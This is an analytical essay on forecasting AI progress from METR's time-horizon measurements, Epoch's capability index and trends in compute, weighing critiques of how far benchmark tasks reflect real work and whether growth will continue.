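Fitting the line is mostly measurement, although someone has to decide which years to include. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so the choice of measure affects whether progress looks exponential at all. The other steps depend much more on judgement. Extending the line assumes that whatever drove past growth will continue. Naming a level requires judging what a system at that level could do, and deciding whether to prepare depends on how bad the outcome might be and what the preparations cost.

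### How METR measures a time horizon

AI systems ace most benchmarks soon after researchers publish them, and scores on an old test can't be compared with scores on its harder replacement. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, nobody had a test both easy enough to register GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph in 2019, and hard enough to challenge the models of 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, solved this problem for METR by rating easy and hard tasks alike by how long each takes a skilled person.

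They assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software and related research. Sixty-six were single decisions that take between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script from four files. Another 97 came from a collection called HCAST and ranged from a minute to about 30 hours. The other seven were research engineering problems that take an expert about eight hours. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute. Fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times as fast takes eight hours.

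METR got these times from more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by people who knew the relevant field but not the particular project. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) explains that a task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. A single slow worker raises the geometric mean less than the ordinary average. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half.

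Thirteen AI models from 2019 to 2025 then attempted the same tasks, and a program scored the results automatically. For each model, the researchers fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that describes how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β describes how steeply success falls with task length, and h is the model's time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50 per cent. A model with a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6 (an illustrative value) would complete 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks, half of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of five-hour tasks. Its 80 per cent horizon would therefore be a fifth of its 50 per cent horizon, about the ratio that Kwa and colleagues found.

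People often misunderstand these numbers. A one-hour horizon means that the model completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour, though it may finish them in a few minutes. It doesn't mean that the model can do anything a person can do in an hour, because it fails the other half and the tasks are mostly programming.

Finally, the researchers plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on a logarithmic scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

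### The doubling time gets shorter

The individual results suggest that growth later sped up. The journalist Timothy Lee lists METR's figures for several well-known models in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last column below is calculated from the others.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since the model above |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | |
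| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3 months |

Kwa and colleagues had already suspected an acceleration in 2024, but they had data from only a few models. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time, as of August 2025, at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

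METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks to 228 in January and more than doubled the number that take eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. The new tasks changed the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 only modestly, from the 4 hours 50 minutes mentioned in AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) to 5 hours 20 minutes. But METR now reported three doubling times: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January update, summed up the change as growth of about 10 times a year instead of 3.3. Tenfold growth a year is a doubling every 3.6 months.

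METR's three January figures come from the same chart but differ because they start in different years. A doubling time of 196 days means that horizons grow about 3.6-fold a year, while 89 days means about 17-fold. People who think a new training method changed the trend in 2024 will prefer the recent figure, while those who think two years is too short to establish a trend will prefer the longer record. The data alone can't settle this. *METR Time Horizons* uses the fast rate as evidence for AGI in about three years, but still expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027.

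Meanwhile METR was running out of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 had completed 14 at least once. Its horizon of 12 hours therefore had a confidence interval from five hours to 66. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. In the spring, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and described any figure above 16 hours as unreliable. Harder tasks are expensive to make. Timing two people on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

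METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the old ones. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially, though models were weaker at tasks that require judgement.

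Nine days later ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human timings could affect the results. A systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. If METR overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, all the points on the chart would move up by the same amount and the slope would stay the same. The slope would be wrong only if the error grew or shrank with task length, for example because METR had recruited better people for harder tasks. ErnestScribbler could not check that without more data from METR.

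### Extending the line

If the horizon at a starting date t₀ is H₀, and it doubles every d months, the horizon at a later date t is

$$H(t) = H_0 \times 2^{(t - t_0)/d}$$

Reaching a horizon of H therefore takes d × log₂(H/H₀). The table starts from 16 hours in spring 2026 and uses doubling times of 3.6 months, which matches tenfold growth a year, and seven months, the original figure.

| Horizon | Doublings needed | If d = 3.6 months | If d = 7 months |
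|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.4 | 12 months, spring 2027 | 24 months, spring 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 25 months, spring 2028 | 49 months, spring 2030 |

The starting point is uncertain because 16 hours was a lower bound at the edge of what METR could measure. If the true figure was 32 hours, every date in the table would be one doubling earlier (3.6 or seven months). A stricter standard of success makes the dates later. The technologist Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80 per cent horizon of four hours. That is two doublings short of 16, so a system that completes a working month's task four times out of five would arrive about seven or 14 months later than the table shows.

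In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected AI to reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. Extended from the spring 2026 figure, even the slower trend line reaches that horizon before late 2028.

Extrapolations become much less useful as they get longer. After five years, a 16-hour time horizon would grow to about three working years if it doubled every seven months, and to about 830 working years if it doubled every 3.6 months. METR could not time anyone on an 830-year task, and it isn't clear what a horizon that long would mean. Even over shorter periods, each tenfold increase may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from three minutes to 30 minutes was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

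### Epoch's index and the growth of computing power

Other measures have risen too. Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A model scores higher for doing well on harder benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as hard if good models do badly on it, so Epoch has to estimate model capability and benchmark difficulty together. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch estimates the recent rise at 14 or 15 points a year.

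The index has risen roughly in a straight line while time horizons have risen exponentially. The two trends are compatible because, according to Naam, every five points on the index went with a doubling of the 80 per cent horizon among the models METR had tested. At 14 or 15 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. The five-point rule comes from comparing the index with METR's results for the same models, so this estimate offers little independent confirmation of METR's trend.

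The rule is more useful for estimating the horizons of models that METR can no longer measure well. Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, used a similar index from Anthropic to estimate that the best models in autumn 2026 could complete tasks 30 to 40 hours long. If he means with 50 per cent success, his estimate is roughly what the seven-month line predicts, starting from 16 hours in the spring, and about half of what the 3.6-month line predicts. One indirect estimate is weak evidence of a slowdown, but it is a good reason to keep both columns in the table.

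Epoch also examined whether progress has sped up in general and found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. It found none on another test, WeirdML V2, but it had only about a year of data from before the change, so it could have missed one.

The computing power used to train an AI model is easier to define than the model's capability because it is a count of arithmetic operations. Kwa and colleagues cite an estimate by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez that this computing power doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. A later estimate puts growth for leading models at more than fourfold a year, or a doubling roughly every six months. The estimates cover different sets of models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an AI trend can slow considerably and still be very fast.

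More computing power doesn't guarantee a better model, but people who argue from trends care about it because it helps explain why capability has risen. It is also fairly predictable, since companies plan data centres years before they use them.

### Todd's case for AGI by 2030

In 2025 Benjamin Todd combined these trends into an argument that AGI could well arrive by about 2030. He uses AGI to mean roughly AI that matches people at most knowledge work. He examines what has been driving progress and considers how long each driver can last, so he doesn't have to assume that past trends will continue.

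AI models are improving partly because training runs are getting larger. Computing power for leading models grows about fourfold a year, and better methods make each unit of it about three times as effective each year. Together, these increase what Todd calls effective compute twelvefold a year, or about 250,000 times over five years. Todd expects that by around 2028 someone will have trained a model with 300,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. He points out that effective compute grew by the same factor between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which could beat most high-school students at college entrance exams. The 2028 model might cost $10 billion to train, which companies that make $50 billion to $100 billion a year in profit can afford.

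Another driver is reinforcement learning, in which developers give a model problems with checkable answers and reinforce the reasoning that leads to correct answers. On a set of science questions written for people with PhDs, GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing in 2023. A year later o1, which OpenAI had trained in this way, scored 70 per cent, about as well as the PhDs. Todd thought there was plenty of room to expand this training, because the Chinese company DeepSeek had probably spent only about $1 million on it for its own reasoning model. Models also began to use more computing power while answering, which let them think usefully for the equivalent of about an hour instead of a minute. Finally, developers were building better software to help models use tools and finish tasks with many steps.

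Todd expected all four drivers to last until at least 2028. On METR's chart, the length of tasks AI could do had grown from a few seconds in 2020 to almost an hour by 2024, and he concluded that it would reach several weeks by 2028. He thinks the exact threshold for AGI is arbitrary, and that the important level is the one at which AI can do much of the work of AI research, because progress might then speed itself up.

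Todd also argues that the next few years matter more than later ones, because there won't be enough money or people for chip spending and the number of researchers to keep multiplying at present rates much beyond 2030. He concludes that we will probably either get AGI by around 2030 or see progress slow significantly. On this view, someone who expects AGI in 2060 needs to explain why it would arrive after progress has slowed rather than during the current period of rapid growth.

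The weakest part of the argument is the comparison with GPT-2 and GPT-4. Todd can calculate that the increase in effective compute will be the same, but he has to assume that it will produce a comparable improvement in ability, and that the improvement will extend to work that nobody can score automatically. He admits that AI might continue to struggle with long, vague projects that require a lot of background knowledge, in which case it would remain a tool. His forecast for task length looks cautious so far, since even the slower line in the table above reaches one working month in spring 2028.

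### Which level matters, and when to start preparing

Nobody has shown how long a time horizon an AI system would need to do what Carlsmith's first premise describes, which includes making plans and beating the best humans at tasks that bring power. A time horizon of a month on programming tasks might be enough to automate much of AI research, or the horizon might need to be a year or more.

A working year is 12 times as long as a working month, or about 3.6 doublings. Requiring AI to complete year-long tasks instead of month-long ones therefore delays the forecast by only 13 months if horizons double every 3.6 months, and by 25 months if they double every seven. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues write that even if their measurements are wrong by a factor of 10, the trend would still lead within a decade to AI that can do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. Naam,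 who thinks the charts are badly misleading, accepts that only seven doublings would make up for a hundredfold error. But he objects that the gap between the charts and real work is widening, in which case more doublings on the chart would not close it.

A government can decide when to start preparing by counting backwards from the date it needs to be ready. Suppose it needs two years to pass a law and to hire and train inspectors, and wants them in place before AI can do a month's work unaided. It should have started in spring 2025 if the faster line is right, or in spring 2026 if the slower one is. It doesn't need to be sure that either line is right. A town facing a one in four chance of a flood next winter has good reason to order sandbags in the summer, provided they are cheap and effective. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* accordingly presents the chart as a basis for forward-looking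 policy.

The flood comparison assumes the water would do damage. A person can accept every number in this argument without alarm if she thinks an AI able to do a year's programming would just be a very good programmer. The trends support Carlsmith's first premise and give it a rough date, but whether such a system would seek power, and whether people could stop it, are separate questions.

### Why advocates prefer trends to opinions

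METR publishes its analysis code and much of its data, so outsiders can check its work in a way they can't check a personal estimate such as Evan Hubinger's. ErnestScribbler, for example, redid the calculation and found that the doubling time held up. People who argue from trends also say that their method protects them from their own hunches, including alarming ones. In early 2025 Greenblatt saw reasonably compelling arguments that a surge in reinforcement learning might bring horizons of eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of only two or three hours, and he concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate but not much faster. Second Thoughts similarly considered the original study evidence against the most aggressive forecasts of AGI.

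Sceptics' intuitions have also been wrong. In 2022 Yann LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. Within a year, GPT-4 answered the question correctly. People who argue from trends can easily pick out examples like this, and LeCun's broader doubts don't depend on this one.

METR's first forecast is a better test because it gave numbers. Starting from a time horizon of 50 minutes in early 2025, a seven-month doubling time implies a little over three hours by spring 2026. METR measured at least 16 hours, about five times the forecast. Even so, someone who trusted the forecast would have been much closer than someone who expected progress to stall.

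One participant in Field's survey compared such forecasts to predicting the stock market. The comparison isn't quite fair, because investors who notice that a share price is rising predictably buy until it stops being predictable, and nothing similar happens when people notice that AI is improving. But the participant is right that trends can break, and the trends people cite are not a random sample. METR's chart became famous partly because its points lie so close to a line, while few people have heard of WeirdML. Forecasters also still have to rely on their own opinion to choose between a doubling time of 89 days and one of 196.

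Expert forecasts now differ from the trend on a question we can check fairly soon. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2030 as their median date for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success. Claude Mythos Preview already had an 80 per cent success rate on four-hour tasks, one doubling short of eight hours, so both trend lines reach that level by the end of 2026. Some of the experts may have had harder or messier tasks in mind than METR's. If they meant the same kind of task, their median date is more than three years later than the trend's.

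## Do the trend lines measure real capability?

The experts' later date makes sense if real software work is harder for AI than METR's test tasks. Critics of the chart give several reasons to think so, and some would weaken the forecast much more than others.

### Tidy tasks and uncertain timings

One of METR's tasks is to write code that processes payments in different currencies and time zones without counting any of them twice. Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph* that experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average, working from a complete 3,000-word specification. In a company, an engineer might spend the first week finding out what the rules were. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that goals change, and that people may disagree about whether the work was good.

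METR's researchers had said much the same about their own tasks. They noted that a program marks every answer, the task environment changes only when the AI changes it, and a single mistake rarely makes the AI fail. They also rated the tasks for 16 kinds of messiness, and in the original study no model succeeded at more than 30 per cent of the messier half. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, thinks this should have been the headline result. It shows that the models of early 2025 were much weaker at realistic work than METR's chart implied, but we can't tell from a single low score how fast models have improved since.

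Witkin's criticism of the human timings is more damaging. For the 97 tasks that make up most of the chart, METR had 286 successful human attempts, or about three per task. It found the engineers mainly through its employees' professional contacts and paid them by the hour. Only the fastest person on each task could earn a speed bonus, so Witkin thinks most of the engineers had a reason to dawdle. The engineers also didn't know the code. METR's own staff fixed problems in software they maintained between five and 18 times as fast as outsiders did.

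ErnestScribbler's reanalysis showed that timing errors barely change the doubling time unless they grow or shrink with task length. Witkin thinks they probably do, because a specialist can save little time on a one-minute task but a lot on a long one.

Suppose he is right, and a task that METR lists at 16 hours would take a specialist only 1.6 hours, while one-minute tasks really do take a minute. Going from one minute to 1.6 hours takes 6.6 doublings, compared with 9.9 to reach 16 hours. With fewer doublings in the same period, a doubling time of seven months would become about 10.5 months, and one of 3.6 months would become 5.4. That is a large correction, but the growth would still be exponential.

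Another error has the opposite effect and makes progress look slower than it is. METR's researchers watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of five to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A few minutes of reading hardly matters on an eight-hour task, so subtracting that time would shorten the short tasks by a much larger proportion than the long ones, and progress would look faster. Nobody has enough data to say which error is larger.

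Some models may also have seen the answers in training. Of the 35 task families Witkin could check, 21 consisted of tasks that were already public, and 11 of those had public solutions. This would exaggerate the trend if newer models had memorised more solutions than older ones, which is plausible but unproven.

At least one mistake in the analysis did affect the slope. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error in how it fitted its curves. The correction reduced the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and those of earlier models by less. A 20 per cent fall is about a third of a doubling, so the correction delays the forecast by five to ten weeks.

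The figures for how long tasks take people are least reliable for the longest tasks, and the newest models' time horizons fall in that range. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that METR has more often had to guess the human times for these tasks. In January she had expected the best time horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, she concluded that her forecasts had been much too conservative, although she didn't take the 12 hours literally. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that METR's November update puts the time horizon of GPT-6 Astra and similar models at about a working week, with a doubling time of 3.6 months. But most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, so the extended chart relies more heavily on guesses.

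METR's defenders reply that tests in other subjects have produced similar trends. In a comment on Transformer, which published his essay, Witkin answers that people guessed many of those timings too, and that AI companies train their models to do well on all of these tests. He is right that tests with the same flaws don't confirm one another. Evidence from real work would be much more useful.

### Half the time is not good enough

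Marcus also objected to METR's choice of a 50 per cent success rate. A plumber who fixed only half the leaks he was called to would lose his customers. METR also reports horizons at an 80 per cent success rate, which partly addresses this objection, but many jobs need far higher reliability.

Requiring higher reliability delays the forecast by a fixed number of doublings, as long as the curve relating success to task length keeps its shape. With the illustrative steepness used earlier (β = 0.6), the 99 per cent horizon is about a two-hundredth of the 50 per cent horizon, so a model that completes half of all 16-hour tasks would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about five minutes. Requiring 80 per cent reliability adds a little over two doublings to the forecast. Requiring 99 per cent adds 7.7, or about 28 months at the faster rate and 54 at the slower.

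These figures depend heavily on the fitted curve. In a January note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) explained that it doesn't measure the 80 per cent horizon separately, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, its position and its steepness. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve becomes flatter, which can lower the 80 per cent horizon even though the model is no worse at short tasks. The LessWrong post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* puts the error in METR's 80 per cent horizons at an order of magnitude.

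How reliable a model needs to be depends on whether anyone can check its work. If a model succeeds half the time and a program can test its answers, ten independent attempts would include at least one success 99.9 per cent of the time. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again for the same reason. But if nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, extra attempts don't help.

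People also fail some of METR's tasks, so *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed success rate with a comparison to humans. It defines the horizon as the longest task at which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50 per cent horizon over the same period, and would reach human level in roughly 2026 or 2027. The comparison is fairer in principle, but when AI and human success rates fall about equally fast as tasks get longer, a small rise in one greatly changes the task length at which they cross.

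### Work that a computer cannot mark

In November Kinniment and colleagues tested models on work that requires judgement. They asked models to design new evaluations of AI. METR's staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR rated the evaluations that Claude Opus 5.5 designed "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for those that models had designed a year earlier. That bar is presumably lower than the one METR's staff would set for evaluations they use themselves. Two verbal grades are also not enough to fit a trend line. METR tried only a few tasks of this kind, which Matt Putz, one of its researchers, says are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

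One explanation for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics. An earlier METR experiment suggests that this is only part of the explanation. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model, a task volunteers have competed on since 2024. Timing the training is enough to check the result. METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours for each 1 per cent of extra speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

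Each model could spend up to $10,000. Two older models produced no speedup that METR could distinguish from chance, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 produced speedups of about 1 and 1.5 per cent. METR estimated that for budgets above $3,300, a person would be better value than even the best model. The project's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but that many were unoriginal.

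The human contributors told METR that they had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. If finding a good idea is most of the job, an AI that writes code 50 times as fast may save much less time than we would expect from its test scores. But the cost estimates are very uncertain, and companies have since released stronger models.

### A ruler with unequal units

Lewis's complaint that no scale of AI capability has equal units would apply even if METR had timed everyone perfectly. Suppose each level of a puzzle book takes a typical adult twice as long as the one before, so that level 1 takes a minute and level 10 takes eight and a half hours. A girl who moves up one level every birthday improves steadily if we count levels, but her ability doubles every year if we count minutes. The exponential growth comes from how the author arranged the puzzles, so it gives no reason to expect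 an explosion in her ability.

METR's tasks may resemble the puzzle book, because the time people need tends to multiply as tasks get harder. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 had one of about 12. If hours measured capability directly, this single update would be a bigger advance than everything AI had achieved before it, and few people who used both models would agree with that.

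Small improvements in accuracy on each step can also look large on long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, it completes the whole task 36 per cent of the time. At 98 per cent per step, that rises to 67 per cent. Lewis suspects that a similar effect explains part of the apparent acceleration in 2024. METR's task set combines very short, single-step tasks with longer ones, and the trend steepens at about the point where models had mastered the short ones. If Lewis is right, the recent doubling time of 89 days partly reflects the shift from short tasks to longer ones, and the slower, longer-run figure is a safer guide.

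But we can predict a date without equal units. Whether we count levels or minutes, the girl reaches level 10 on the same birthday. Lewis's argument is a good reason to distrust claims that AI has become "twice as capable", or that a steep curve on a chart proves progress is explosive. It is a much weaker objection to a forecast that AI will complete a month-long task by a certain year, as long as we care about month-long tasks for their own sake.

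The forecast assumes that the line will stay straight, and METR's data can't show whether it will. A comment under *how to game the metr plot* notes that METR could replace its S-shaped curve with many others and still find exponential growth in the past. The post on trajectories compares four reasonable models of how horizons grow over time. They fit the past data about equally well, but their forecasts differ widely.

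### Records from inside the companies

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compares the chart with records of the work that AI companies give their own models. He calculates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Projections from benchmark scores are roughly nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. Hanania cites Naam's work as a reason to think that graphs of AI progress can mislead.

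OpenAI's own documents support the general picture. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI said it now had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, a person still had to step in on more than half of the tasks that would take four to eight hours. Both can be true, because a system that can sometimes finish a three-day task may still need help with most one-day tasks.

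The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Success varied greatly with the kind of work, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs, 35 per cent for launching them, and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that agents still struggled with research judgement and planning experiments, and that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct.

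We can use these percentages to roughly check Naam's figure. If we take the typical task lengths in the two groups to be 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric means) and fit the kind of curve METR uses to the two October figures, the 50 per cent horizon is about 2.2 hours and the 80 per cent horizon about 16 minutes. The match with Naam's figure is partly luck, since two points are very few for fitting a curve, but his figure is clearly not wrong by a factor of ten.

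Naam's 16 minutes is higher than the figure OpenAI's data give directly, because he allowed for researchers sometimes giving agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and for the tools that agents use, which can fail. Without this allowance, the gap would be wider than 33-fold. He describes only the OpenAI figure as adjusted, so the two numbers don't show that Google's models are worse. Google's chart, published with its Gemini 4 Argon model, covers only one period, so it can't show whether the gap there is growing.

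Other features of the comparison probably make the gap look too wide. The projections come from Epoch's index and the rule that five points equal one doubling, which Naam has to extend to models METR hadn't measured. The two sides may also count hours differently. METR timed outsiders who didn't know the code, while an hour of work at OpenAI presumably means an hour for someone who does. Naam says forecasters already expected this to make up to a tenfold difference. If the difference is the full tenfold, the remaining gap is only about 3.3-fold, or less than two doublings.

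### A constant gap and a widening one

Even the full 33-fold gap would be only about five doublings (2⁵ is 32). With a constant gap, AI would reach any given level in real work about 18 months later than projected if horizons double every 3.6 months, or 35 months later if they double every seven. That delay is long enough to matter to a government or an investor, but it would not postpone AGI to the next century.

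A widening gap has a much larger effect, because the real horizon is then doubling more slowly than the chart suggests. The table shows when AI would reach an 80 per cent horizon of one working month (167 hours), counting from October 2026.

| Doubling time | Starting from the projection (9 hours) | Starting from Naam's figure (16 minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | early 2028 | mid-2029 |
| 7 months | spring 2029 | spring 2032 |
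| 14 months | autumn 2031 | 2037 |

Suppose the benchmark horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the horizon on real tasks doubles every 14 months. When the benchmark horizon reached one working month in early 2028, AI would be 80 per cent reliable only on real tasks of about half an hour. Anyone relying on the benchmark trend would expect AI to be able to take over a project, when it would still need checking several times a day.

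Naam argues that the gap is widening, citing the fact that OpenAI's 80 per cent horizon grew far more slowly than the projections between June and October. Faisal reports Naam's estimate that the gap has roughly tripled since June. However, a line that doubles every 3.6 months rises only about 2.2-fold in four months. For the gap to triple, either agents became less reliable at real work or the projection rose faster than the trend line, as it can when one strong new model raises the index.

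The result also depends on the success rate used. The same rough calculation for March gives a 50 per cent horizon of about 50 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 13 minutes. By October these had grown to 2.2 hours and 16 minutes respectively. The real horizon at 50 per cent doubled about every five months, which is between the two rates used above and gives little sign of a stall, but the horizon at 80 per cent barely grew. OpenAI's agents got much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones, though METR's warning about flattened curves applies here too.

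Harder tasks could explain part of this. OpenAI said in September that its agents were handling increasingly complex tasks. People who trust an assistant more give it harder tasks, so the success rate on one-hour tasks can stay flat while the assistant improves. OpenAI could test this by giving each new model the same set of past tasks.

### What would change the date, and what would undo the argument

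Inflated timings of human work, a stricter success rate and a constant gap between test results and real work all push back the date the trend predicts. Their effects overlap, so adding the delays together would overstate the total. Naam's comparison already uses an 80 per cent success standard, messy tasks and the companies' own estimates of human time, so his delay of 18 to 35 months is a fair allowance for all three. The scale objection rules out some dramatic descriptions of the trend but doesn't change the date by itself.

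Errors that grow with task length are more serious, because they lengthen the doubling time. Witkin's version, with generous assumptions, lengthens it by about half. If Naam is right that the gap keeps widening, the delay could be a decade or more, and nobody could use the test results to decide when to start preparing.

The argument would fail if AI's judgement didn't improve, even if AI did very well at checkable tasks. An AI system could then write a month's worth of code but still be unable to choose what to work on, and the chart would be almost no use for predicting when to expect the planning and strategy in Carlsmith's first premise. The move from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is weak evidence against this, and the doubling of OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks is stronger evidence, since those were real assignments. But the 80 per cent horizon at OpenAI has hardly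 moved since March. If it is still around 16 minutes after the benchmark horizon has doubled two or three more times, the sceptics will have been right about what the chart measures.

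## Will the capability trends continue?

Even if we could measure past progress perfectly, we would not know whether it will continue. In 2006 *The Economist* plotted the number of blades on razors over the years, fitted a curve, and jokingly forecast a razor with 14 blades. Manufacturers had added blades to have something new to advertise, and they could do so only until razors became too big to shave under the nose. A trend is worth extending if we have some reason to think its causes will last.

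### Why an S-curve looks exponential

Many quantities grow exponentially for a while and then level off. Bacteria in a dish keep doubling until food runs short, and a chart of their numbers looks like a stretched S. The usual formula is the logistic curve

$$y(t) = \frac{K}{1 + e^{-r(t - t_m)}}$$

where K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t_m is the midpoint, when y reaches half of K. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator makes almost no difference, and the curve is nearly a pure exponential. When y has reached a tenth of its ceiling, it is only 10 per cent below that exponential. Even at the midpoint it is just one doubling behind.

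The confidence intervals on a single METR result are too wide to reveal a gap of one doubling. The gap would show up over several models, because growth at the midpoint is half its early rate. METR found no such slowdown in its November update. This is decent evidence that AI had not passed the midpoint by autumn 2026, but it is of little use for predicting 2027.

People who trust the trends reply that a forecast of a slowdown needs a cause and a date. No exponential lasts for ever, but anyone who relied on that in 2019 failed to predict all the growth since. *METR Time Horizons* suggests a possible cause and date. If the fast growth of 2024 and 2025 came from scaling up reinforcement learning, it could last "probably not much more than another year", so growth would slow in 2026 and return to the old seven-month doubling time in 2027. So far, METR's figures do not show this slowdown. Even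 if it comes, *METR Time Horizons* calculates that two years of fast growth would have made time horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been, which is equivalent to skipping ahead two years.

Epoch AI found some support for that explanation in April 2026. It fitted eight kinds of curve to past results, from a straight line to a hyperbola that rises to infinity on a particular date, and tested how well each predicted results not used to fit it. On three of its four measures, a pair of straight lines predicted best, with one line for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. This links the acceleration to a particular method, which could stop producing gains. Epoch's test was not a fair trial of the S-curve, because none of the eight curves levels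 off at a ceiling, although one could bend downwards at a single point. Progress could also continue through a series of S-curves, if researchers find a new method before the current one is exhausted.

### What the growth depends on

AI has benefited from a one-time head start. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, a 2026 essay, points out that when ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games. Huge amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had already moved to computers. The world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022, doubling about every five months. Some of that growth came from converting existing factories to make AI chips, which can continue only until there are none left to convert.

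Money is probably the clearest limit. Powell, in *Oh Jensen! Thermoeconomics of the AI Bubble*, estimates that capital spending by five large American technology companies rose from 8.1 per cent of their revenue in 2023 to 34 per cent in 2026, and thinks the boom will run into a hard limit. His figures are rough, but if the share kept growing at that rate, capital spending would exceed the companies' entire revenue by 2029. They could borrow for a while, as they have begun to do, or AI could raise their revenue faster. Alberto (2026), in *Weekly Top Picks #114*, reported in February that Anthropic's annualised revenue had reached $14 billion after growing tenfold a year for three years.

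Powell's wall would come at roughly the same time as the limit on chip spending that Benjamin Todd expects around 2030, but Todd considers AGI a real possibility by then and Powell expects a crash. They disagree about how much AI will be able to do by the time funding runs short.

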